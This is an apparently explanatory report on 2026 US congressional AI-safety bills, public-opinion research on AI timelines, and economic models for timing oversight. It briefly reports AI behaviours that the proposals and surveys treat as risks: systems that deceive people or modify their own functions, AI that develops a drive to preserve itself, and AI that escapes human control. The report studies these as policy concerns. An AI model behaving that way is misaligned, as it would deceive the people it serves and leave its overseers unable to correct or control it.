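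The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23 went much further. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on any AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. It would also cover systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. The bill would pause development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get the department's approval before releasing it to the public.

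Sanders argued, without relying on a forecast, that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products even more advanced. Casar argued that no other industry sets safety commitments according to its own tolerance for risk. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2070 could accept the ban, which would impose little burden until then, except where the precursor rules covered ordinary products. The pause is harder to accept with a long timeline because its burden would begin at once.

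The pause would also make companies wait to develop advanced AI until the government has built its oversight, whereas most proposals let development continue in the meantime. The longer the department took, the longer the pause would last. If it needed as long as the gap between the EU AI Act's entry into force and its first high-risk duties, advanced development would stop for more than three years.

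Cruz, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters' account of the terms. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

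A year earlier, Cruz had led the campaign to stop states from regulating AI. The draft would override state AI laws, as he had wanted in 2025, but this time with federal rules attached. That is a simpler explanation for at least part of his shift than shorter forecasts, though they may also have changed his mind. Klobuchar's condition was that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had worked with Blackburn to remove the moratorium, and she still opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

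On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. By September 29, bipartisan talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

### The leaders who did not act

Speaker Mike Johnson planned no broad AI legislation for the few working days left before the House's six-week recess. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards. Johnson said that warnings of human extinction were overstated and that companies could slow down if they wished. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that he also said the United States would lose its edge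 over China under a moratorium on AI development.

Johnson was disputing how dangerous AI is and how much harm restraint would do, and he could hold his views on both and still expect advanced AI in 2028. President Trump's remarks fit a long timeline even less well. In September he called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", but the following week he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead. People who think superintelligence is decades away don't usually describe the race for it in those terms.

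One lawmaker did resist the pressure because of doubts about a forecast. The lawmaker, a Democrat who spoke to Solender anonymously, was the ranking member of a committee, meaning its most senior member from the minority party. The ranking member said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who bring extreme predictions to Congress usually damage their own credibility. Predicting a near date can therefore put off some of the officials it is meant to spur to action. Yet the same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI because it would save other committees' staff from having to learn the subject in depth.

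Several senators wanted such a committee. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed one soon after Coxon's warning, and New Mexico's Ben Ray Luján called for a similar one later that month, as reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026), Zoë Baird, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, proposed a commission that would include outside experts as well as members of Congress and produce a first report within six months. She would require embedded reviewers and government safety reviews immediately, and leave harder questions, such as which powers a regulator needs, to the commission. This partly answers Kennedy's complaint about studies, because a deadline limits the delay and the first rules wouldn't have to wait for the report. Congress would still need months more to turn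 the report into law.

### Where the measures stood in early December 2026

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). None of the September proposals had become law by the end of November. Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass will lapse when the new one convenes in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Kennedy had told Everett and Gold (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably also in the "lame duck" weeks after them.

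| Proposal | Who would hold the main power | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban and pause | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Unveiled on September 23 |
| Kennedy kill switch | The companies | Paul blocked it on September 16 |
| Lieu–Moran kill switch | The companies and the Department of Homeland Security | Lieu urged support in September |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme | The Energy Department | Sponsors asked for a vote in September |
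| Obernolte–Trahan safety frameworks | The Commerce Department | Sponsors were promoting it in September |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | The federal government, subject to the courts | Talks had stalled by September 29 |
| Select or joint committee | Congress | Democrats were debating it in November |

The Obernolte–Trahan bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and would override state laws on AI development for three years. The draft covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) already included the three-year term.

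After the elections, AI became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate's Democrats. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland was challenging Chuck Schumer, and on November 19 John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both of them asking for a "day-one plan" on AI. His letter proposed a select committee and independent evaluation of models, and suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen's plan includes mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies, liability for developers and a joint committee of both chambers. He wants enforceable rules immediately and a longer-term framework afterwards. *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) described Senate Democrats as still debating how best to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress. On December 4, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights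 on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) still described preventing the worst harms as a goal.

Hickenlooper thought Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Most legislation needs 60 votes there, so they would need at least four Republicans. To override a presidential veto, they would need at least 11 Republican senators, to reach 67 votes, and two thirds of the House. If Trump vetoed every bill and Congress could not override him, a statute would have to wait for the next president in January 2029. That is at least a year after AI 2027 forecasts that AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers. But Trump might well sign something, since his administration considered safety standards in May after seeing what Mythos could do.

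### Dates, parties and jurisdiction

In both fights, the people who named dates mostly worked in the AI industry. Among the members of Congress, Greene said that ten years was too long to predict, Hickenlooper wrote that experts saw a growing risk of catastrophe "in the short term", and the anonymous ranking member rejected someone else's forecast. None of these three reasons included a year when advanced AI would arrive. Hawley, Blumenthal and Van Hollen cited AI-enabled hacking, Sanders cited what the companies had admitted, Cruz and Johnson cited China, and Blackburn cited children and musicians.

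Stated reasons are imperfect evidence of what people believe. A politician who names a year risks ridicule if nothing happens by then, and may prefer to cite an incident that nobody can dispute. Calls for urgency also imply that something could happen fairly soon. Beliefs about timelines may therefore influence members of Congress more than their public statements suggest.

Party explains a good deal, especially what reached a vote. Republicans controlled both chambers in September, and their leaders declined to bring up a broad AI bill. Many Democrats spoke of AI as a task for 2027, when they hoped to be in charge. Hickenlooper was frank about the electoral motive, calling the two years before the presidential election an "audition" and saying a select committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust. That gives his party a deadline of November 2028, regardless of AI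 forecasts. Democrats also blocked a Republican bill on the energy costs of data centres, saying it didn't go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. But party is a poor guide to individual members' positions. Kennedy and Paul are both Republicans, and Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers "all over the map" within each party.

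Much of the remaining disagreement is about jurisdiction. The six bills give their main powers to different bodies. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, defended her choice of the Commerce Department by saying it was more open to the public than the national security agencies. Some House members disliked the proposal for a select committee because it could take work from their own committees. Members also argued over state laws in both 2025 and 2026, and those who agreed that AI was dangerous could still disagree about whether states such as California or the federal government should regulate it.

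The better test is whether the same people changed their positions as forecasts shortened. Cantwell held much the same view of overriding state laws in both years. Cruz moved towards federal safety rules, though he still supported preemption. Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the moratorium, publicly disagreed when Trump called the danger a hoax in September 2026, and suggested that the industry design rules that Congress could partly write into law. Something changed for Cruz and Tillis between the two fights, but shorter forecasts, the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings from Anthropic's staff all reached them within a few months, so we can't tell from their conduct which of these mattered.

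## What surveys and experiments show about timelines and policy views

An experiment can separate the effect of forecasts from that of other events, which the record in Congress can't do. Researchers can randomly assign people different forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, keep everything else the same, and compare the policies they support afterwards.

### An experiment with three dates

Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran the most direct test in March 2024, with 2,440 American adults. They told three randomly chosen groups that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, giving each a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and gave a control group no date (UC Merced, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). The texts said experts expected AI and robotics to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers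 to nurses. Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, said how worried they were, and rated several policies.

Earlier forecast dates did not significantly increase worry about job loss, and they generally did not increase support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a date, those participants were modestly more worried about unemployment than the control group, but their policy views were no different. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly on its own. The researchers suggest that people may have found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption.

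These results are weaker evidence about the effect of timelines on policy views than they seem, because the texts barely changed participants' estimates of when job losses would happen. An experiment can test that effect only if it shortens participants' timelines, and a short text with a date in it doesn't do this well. Someone who came to expect advanced AI by 2030 might still change their mind about policy.

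The experiment could also have missed modest effects. If the four groups were the same size, each had about 610 people. A comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, but will often miss a smaller one.

More importantly, Menon and Zhang asked about job policies, not safety oversight. A government can pay for retraining after people lose their jobs, so a short timeline is only a weak reason to fund retraining in advance. The case for early oversight depends on harm that nobody could undo, but the texts participants read were about unemployment. The participants were also members of the public, and a senator's aide who has spent months hearing forecasts from trusted experts might respond differently.

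Menon and Zhang drew on construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about distant events than about near ones. *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction*, a later replication that tested the theory on 2,941 participants, reports that distance in time had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study of the theory. Psychologists therefore now have less reason to expect a date alone to change how people think about a risk.

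### Changing what people expect AI to do

Information about AI's effects seems to influence policy views more than information about timelines. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). Without any prompting, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. A statement predicting fewer jobs and worse working conditions raised this by 6.7 percentage points, a balanced statement raised it by 4.0, and an optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6. Menon and Zhang's groups were probably too small to detect the smaller effects and may have been too small to detect the largest.

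However, each statement was written as a politician's speech and ended by promising policies to match, so some participants may have responded to the promise instead of the prediction. The effect on particular policies was also less clear, since all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. Participants also overstated their willingness to act. Almost 43% said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% did.

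Other experiments suggest that information about AI affects support for some policies but not others. Battiston and colleagues cite work by Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers videos of a language model doing the core task they performed most often. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. This is another reason not to assume that Menon and Zhang's results for basic income would hold for safety rules.

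People can also change their policy views without feeling more threatened. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of their 1,041 British participants use generative AI. Those participants didn't feel more at risk, but they became more positive about the technology and more supportive of progressive social policy.

Beliefs about catastrophe can shift quickly, at least in a receptive audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. The audience's median estimate of that risk, if AI development went unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no control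 group, so the results are weak evidence about the wider public. They do suggest that an hour or two of argument may change beliefs that a single date does not.

### What divides AI experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in AI research or engineering and received 111 responses. About two thirds of respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only 9%, about ten people, were AI safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

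The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a badly behaved system, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself, and they were more worried.

Respondents who were familiar with safety research tended to be more concerned. For example, 15% of those who knew about "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the links were modest. Thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated had a correlation of only −0.23 with knowing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with different goals will tend to pursue some of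 the same subgoals. Learning about safety research may make people worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read it.

Field's survey is less informative about timelines because its question about timing was when people *should* build AGI, not when they will. Respondents who wanted AGI sooner tended to be less concerned about it, but wanting AGI sooner is a policy preference, so this result can't show whether forecasts influence such preferences.

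The statement closest to a forecast was that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% agreed with it. On a five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.86 and academics 3.18. This fits the usual association between short timelines and concern, but the statement combines a date with a judgment about whether that date matters, so two people who both expect AGI in 2050 could answer differently. Also, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% must have held that view while also agreeing that AGI is too far away to worry about.

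Field also asked respondents to read one of four passages, including one from Aschenbrenner's prediction of superintelligence within a few years. Their opinions hardly changed, but only 87 people reached this part of the survey, roughly 22 per passage, so it could have detected only very large changes.

### Similar forecasts, different policies

Economists and the public can hold similar views about the pace of AI and still want very different policies. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress was by 2030, and whether the United States should adopt six economic policies. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

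| | Economists | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of slow progress | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| Average probability of moderate progress | 47.4% | 41.0% |
| Average probability of rapid progress | 14.0% | 18.1% |
| Support for a universal basic income | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Support for a federal job guarantee | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The two groups differed by about four percentage points on rapid progress but by 43 points on the job guarantee. Their median forecasts for economic growth and workforce participation were also similar. Economists expected the job guarantee to bring more people into the workforce than any of the other five policies, yet few of them supported it. Their objections must have come from something else, such as its cost or their view of what governments do well.

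Karger and colleagues recorded each group's support for policies but did not ask what people would support if progress were slow or rapid. The figures therefore show that views on pace can't explain this gap between the groups, but not whether an economist who came to expect rapid progress would change position. Some respondents wrote that rapid progress would make policies such as a basic income more likely, or even inevitable. They were predicting that governments would react to disruption, not calling for them to act beforehand.

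The paper also separates two sources of disagreement among economists about growth in 2030. Differences over how fast AI will progress accounted for 0.3% of the total variance in their forecasts, while differences over what would happen at a given level of progress accounted for 16.1%. Most of the remaining variance came from each economist's own uncertainty. The split is imprecise because two people who chose "rapid" may have imagined different AI systems. It also covers only economic growth, and people who fear loss of control might disagree more about dates.

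### What predicts support for regulation

Perceived risk is the most consistent predictor of support for regulating AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. People who thought AI was risky or knew more about it were more likely to agree that it requires regulation. Support also rose with age, education and income. Political ideology, trust in government and trust in technology firms made no significant difference.

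Lundgren and Tallberg then had participants choose between hypothetical sets of rules. Participants chose rules that put safety first more often than rules that put innovation first, by a margin of 12 percentage points. This preference was stronger among people who found AI risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally.

Trust mattered more in the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 Americans. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found that people who saw more risk or trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. People who trusted AI companies or the technology were less likely to support these measures. Differences in the questions may explain why these results conflict with those of the seven-country study.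 Someone who distrusts the government can agree that AI "requires regulation" but might hesitate to let that government ban a technology.

The AIMS researchers have assumed that dates matter too, writing in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* that policymakers should expect more public support for AI legislation if people expect AGI or something similar within five years. That is plausible, but Menon and Zhang's results give some reason for doubt. It's also unclear how firmly most people hold a timeline. The AIMS researchers found that the public expected AGI sooner than experts did. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked in spring 2026 when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, the public's median answer was 2037, later than the experts' median of 2030.

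Many Americans want strict rules without expecting a sudden leap in AI's abilities. In an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Few thought AI at the level of human experts would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

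Evidence on officials is scarcer. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023. Support for regulation rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The officials may have come to expect powerful AI sooner, but they may also have been reacting to ChatGPT itself and a year of alarming news. Party predicted the policies they preferred better than the effects they expected AI to have.

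### Why a correlation would not be enough

Even if a survey found that people with short timelines were much more likely to support early oversight, it wouldn't show that their timelines had caused the support. Their policy views could instead have shaped their timelines, which is known as reverse causation. Someone who dislikes regulation has a reason to find long forecasts convincing, because they make waiting look responsible. A forecast that makes restraining AI companies seem urgent may be readily accepted by someone who already distrusts them. This doesn't require dishonesty, since people often examine an argument less critically when they like its conclusion.

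Social circles could also produce the correlation. A graduate student who joins an AI safety group may pick up both short timelines and support for oversight from colleagues, while a friend at a software startup may pick up long timelines and opposition to oversight. Political party could have a similar effect, because voters often take cues from their party's leaders.

For example, suppose there are two social circles of 100 people each. In the first, 80% have short timelines and 80% support early oversight. In the second, both figures are 20%. Within each circle, timelines make no difference, so people with short and long timelines are equally likely to support oversight. But if a pollster combines the circles, 68% of people with short timelines support oversight, compared with 32% of those with long ones. The pollster would see a large gap even though changing someone's timeline would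 not change their view on oversight.

Asking about party, job and education would help, but it is hard to measure everything people absorb from those around them. Surveying the same people repeatedly would show whether changes in their timelines came before changes in their policy views. Even then, a dramatic event such as the Hugging Face attack could cause both changes, with one appearing sooner than the other.

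### The experiment that is missing

In June, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a Cornell University trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, with 1,500 planned participants and a measure of support for AI regulation. They planned to vary whether a video presented technology as a substitute for human labour or as a complement to it. The trial would not fill the gap because they did not plan to vary arrival dates. The registry entry lists no results.

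In a better test, researchers would first ask participants for their own timelines, then show them substantial, credible evidence for either an early or a late date, such as the AI 2027 team's case or the reasoning of forecasters who expect AGI around 2050. Both groups would read the same description of what the AI could do. Half of each group would read that its harms could be permanent, and the other half that society could repair them. If the argument for early oversight describes how people think, an early date should matter more to those who read about permanent harm.

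After presenting the evidence, researchers would ask for timelines again to check that they had changed, and would ask about specific safety measures, such as mandatory testing or a government power to block a model's release. If evidence that AI will arrive early shortened the average timeline by eight years and raised support for testing by four points, the effect would be half a point per year. That calculation works only if the evidence affects policy views solely by changing timelines. An early forecast might also make AI sound more dangerous, so researchers would need to measure perceived risk as well.

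To test for reverse causation, researchers could give another group arguments for or against regulation, without mentioning dates, and then ask when advanced AI will arrive. If people who read arguments against regulation predicted later dates than people who read arguments for it, their policy views would be influencing their forecasts.

The experiment would need about 4,400 people in each of the two groups compared to reliably detect a three-point difference in support. That is feasible with the public but not with Congress, where even if all 535 members took part, a comparison of two halves could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. Researchers could more realistically recruit state legislators and congressional aides, and question them again several months later to see whether any change had lasted.

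## When the arrival date changes the decision

Simple arithmetic can show how much a forecast of AI's arrival should affect views on regulating it in advance. Suppose a legislature can start building oversight of AI now or in three years. If advanced AI arrives before even the early version is ready, neither choice helps. If it arrives after both would be ready, starting now only adds years of cost. Starting now improves safety only if AI arrives between the two completion dates, so legislators most need forecasters to estimate the probability that it will.

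### A model of starting now or later

The model below is an illustration and doesn't come from the literature. It has five quantities:

- F(t) is the probability that advanced AI arrives within t years.
- L is the lead time, in years.
- d is the number of years the legislature is thinking of waiting.
- H is the harm that oversight would prevent if it were working when AI arrived.
- c is the yearly cost of having oversight early, including inspectors' salaries, companies' compliance work and the benefits people lose when products come out late.

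Oversight works from year L if the legislature starts now, and from year L + d if it waits. Starting now therefore prevents H with probability F(L + d) − F(L), and costs c for each of the d extra years. It beats waiting when

H × [F(L + d) − F(L)] > c × d

H is an average over possible outcomes. For example, if advanced AI had a 10% chance of causing a disaster worth $10 trillion, and oversight would remove a fifth of that chance, H would be 2% of $10 trillion, or $200 billion. If oversight cost $10 billion a year, H would equal 20 years of costs. Starting now is justified when that number of years, H/c, is greater than d divided by the probability that advanced AI arrives in the gap.

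A simple curve for the forecast is F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the median. With a ten-year median, AI has a 50% chance of arriving by year 10 and a 75% chance by year 20. If the lead time and the delay are both three years, the results are:

| Median | Probability of arrival between years 3 and 6 | H/c above which starting now is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.11 | 27 |
| 3 years | 0.25 | 12 |
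| 10 years | 0.15 | 20 |
| 25 years | 0.07 | 41 |

At the example's ratio of 20, someone with a three-year median should start now, someone with a 25-year median should wait, and someone with a ten-year median could go either way. The date changes the decision only because the ratio is between 12 and 41. Everyone in the table should wait if the ratio is below 12 and start now if it is above 41. People who think the disaster could be human extinction will probably put the ratio far above 41, so they can reasonably be impatient with arguments about dates.

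The two medians differ more than eightfold, but the thresholds differ only about 3.4-fold. One reason is that half of the short-timeline forecaster's probability falls in the first three years, when a law with a three-year lead time can't help. Disagreements about H and c can easily be larger. Narayanan and Kapoor note that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe often differ by factors of ten or more, and H is proportional to that probability. With costs of $10 billion a year, someone who has a 25-year median and puts H at $500 billion should start now, while someone who has a three-year median and puts H at $100 billion should wait. If officials would replace good precautions with worse ones, as Ball fears, H is negative and starting isn't justified whatever the arrival date.

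Published forecasts produce a wider spread than the simple curve does. In early 2026, Kokotajlo put 35% of the probability of advanced AI on the next presidential term. With a three-year lead time, a law begun in January 2026 would have started working at the beginning of that term, and one begun four years later at the end. Dividing the four-year delay by 0.35 gives a threshold of about 11. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Spread evenly over 13 years, that puts less than 5% in any three-year gap, and dividing three by that probability gives a threshold of about 65. The two thresholds differ about sixfold, which is still less than many disagreements about the risk.

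The shape of a forecast can matter more than its median. The simple curve leaves some chance of arrival in every year, including the next one. Another forecast could have the same 25-year median but leave almost no chance of arrival within ten years. If it followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years, the chance of arrival between years 3 and 6 would be less than one in ten thousand, and the threshold would exceed 40,000. A long timeline is therefore a strong argument for waiting if the forecaster is confident in it, and a fairly weak one otherwise.

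### Very short timelines and faster measures

Someone with a one-year median needs a higher ratio to justify a law with a three-year lead time than someone with a ten-year median does. With a one-year median, the simple curve gives an 87.5% chance that AI arrives before the law takes effect. The case for the law is strongest when the median is three years, matching the lead time, and weakens as the median gets shorter or longer.

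This result depends heavily on how quickly a measure takes effect. The next table keeps the three-year delay but changes the lead time. An executive order might take effect in about six months. The longer lead time is roughly that of the EU's rules for high-risk systems.

| Median | H/c needed, lead time of six months | H/c needed, lead time of six and a half years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 310 |
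| 3 years | 7 | 27 |
| 10 years | 17 | 25 |
| 25 years | 38 | 45 |

For someone who expects AI within about a year, which measure to choose matters far more than whether to start now or wait. For someone whose median estimate is 25 years away, a measure's lead time hardly matters. A legislator with a ten-year median should be slightly more willing than one with a three-year median to begin a law that takes as long as the EU's, even though shorter timelines usually go with more support for regulation.

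### What a legislature can learn by waiting

Governments wait not only to lower costs but also because they hope to know more later. Economists have studied the value of waiting for more information since the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) developed the idea of option value for irreversible decisions, such as whether to build on wild land.

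Suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide later. A dam built now would earn 2 in the first period and 10 in the second, for a total of 12, while a dam built later would earn only the 10. Left undammed, the valley will be worth either 0 or 16 in the second period, with equal probability, and the government will know which before it has to decide. Waiting is better, because the government can then build the dam if the valley proves worthless and keep the valley if it proves valuable, for an average return of half of 10 plus half of 16, or 13. A government that planned around the valley's average value of 8 would build now, because it would expect to earn only 10 by waiting.

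The rise from 10 to 13 is the option value. Fisher (1997) restates the model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* and writes this value as the expected value of the best choice after learning, minus the value of the choice that looks best on average beforehand. It can't be negative, because a government can ignore what it learns, but it can be zero. The OECD explains that a delay has this kind of value only if the decision is irreversible, the outcome is uncertain and the decision-maker can learn more.

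Both sides of the argument over AI can use this reasoning because they disagree about which choice resembles the dam. Supporters of early oversight think it is training a system that might escape control. Critics think it is passing a law that might create a bad agency or protect a few large companies. The MIT economist Robert Pindyck described the same conflict over pollution in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998). He pointed out that permanent damage is a reason to act earlier than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would suggest, while unrecoverable spending on a policy is a reason to act later.

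The second effect can be large. In Pindyck's simplest case, none of the policy's cost can be recovered and the harm done by each unit of pollution changes unpredictably. Uncertainty then raises the level of harm at which the government should act by a factor of γ/(γ − 1), where γ depends on the discount rate and on how much the harm fluctuates. With a discount rate of 4% and harm that fluctuates by about 20% a year with no trend, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the harm is twice the level at which it would otherwise act. But this version has no sudden catastrophe, so it fits gradual damage from AI better than loss of control.

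Even on climate change, where they have much more data than on AI, economists disagree about whether economic or environmental irreversibility usually matters more. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, writes that the economic kind, which comes from unrecoverable costs and political inflexibility, is often larger. But *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that irreversible damage typically dominates under realistic assumptions about the climate, which supports a carbon tax soon. Waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better when they learn slowly and could soon cross a tipping point. A short AI timeline resembles the second situation unless research on AI's dangers speeds up as much as AI does.

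The simple model can include the risk of a lasting mistake. Suppose an early law has a 30% chance of containing a flaw that three years of study would have prevented, and that the flaw costs as much each year as the oversight itself. If the flaw lasts 20 years, as the worst parts of the US encryption controls might have, it adds an average of six years of costs to the original three. With a ten-year median, the ratio needed to justify the law then rises from 20 to 59. If legislators can remove the flaw after two years, the ratio rises only to 24. With a three-year median and the 20-year flaw, the ratio would be 36. In this example, how easily legislators can correct a law matters more than whether AI is three or ten years away.

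### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman, applies this kind of reasoning to AI. It models an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some industries that have already switched will be unable to go back. For example, schools might be unable to remove language models from teaching even after it became clear that students were learning less.

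Nobody knows at the start whether AI will cause a disaster, but each year without one is mild evidence that it won't. An industry should adopt AI when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the current chance of disaster, the chance that the industry can't switch back, and the size of the damage. Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting with the safest industries and speeding up as confidence grows.

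Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster will ever occur and an average wait of 20 years if one is coming. When it occurs, half of the industries that have switched to the new technology would be unable to switch back, and would suffer damages of one to five times their output. Under these assumptions, the optimal time to full adoption is about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

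When the potential damage is large, faster progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. A more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it, so the damage also grows faster. And if the benefits are growing quickly, society gives up little by waiting a short time, compared with the benefits still to come. When damages are smaller than the technology's output, faster progress instead justifies faster adoption. Someone who expects rapid progress therefore also needs to judge how bad the harm could be before concluding whether society should slow down or hurry.

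A short wait might also provide little evidence about the risk of a disaster. By the model's formula for updating beliefs, three years without a disaster would lower the estimated chance of one from 20% to only about 18%, and 20 years without one would lower it to about 8%. If advanced AI is three years away, a government that waits for a disaster-free record to reassure it will have learned almost nothing about the risk by the time the technology arrives.

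Companies that bear only part of the damage will switch too early, so Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing use of the technology, with higher taxes where switching back would be harder. Another option is to keep it out of the most dangerous industries until it seems safe enough. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, likewise conclude that an unregulated market would probably reduce AI's risks less than is best for society.

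These results are a better guide to rules on using AI than to rules on building it, since loss of control over an AI model could begin before any industry adopted it. The mathematics also requires the technology's growth rate to stay below the discount rate (4% in the example), so it can't represent the explosive growth that many people with short timelines expect.

Another problem is that regulators would need some idea of the damage beforehand. *Dark Speculation* (2025) makes this criticism and raises the question of what would happen if a regulator greatly overestimated the chance or severity of a catastrophe. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about their model's parameters. They add that any chance of large damages justifies a longer delay, even if the average damage is small. That follows from their assumptions, but it means one exaggerated scenario could keep a useful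 technology out of an industry for years.

### Learning by using AI

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a year without a disaster is informative no matter how few industries have adopted the technology. Arrow and Fisher made a similar assumption about land development. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called it "independent learning" because the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land.

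The conclusion can change if people learn about AI's harms mainly by using it. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that this generally favours faster adoption, because problems then appear sooner and governments can respond to them. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can stop using AI once they see the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use.

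Gans's argument works well for those examples, since a school can try a chatbot for a year and then drop it, but badly for loss of control, because the first clear evidence could be the disaster itself. Outside testers and mandatory incident reports also produce information, as wide use does, so some kinds of early oversight would speed up learning while a legislature decided on stricter rules.

In a newer model, from *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), society learns about a technology both as companies expand it and as time passes. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can reverse the expansion and that companies are more willing to take risks than the public is. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result, whatever the companies privately know, by limiting how far companies may expand the technology in each period and adjusting the limit as information arrives. Going slowly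 now keeps open the option to stop later and gives governments time to build institutions.

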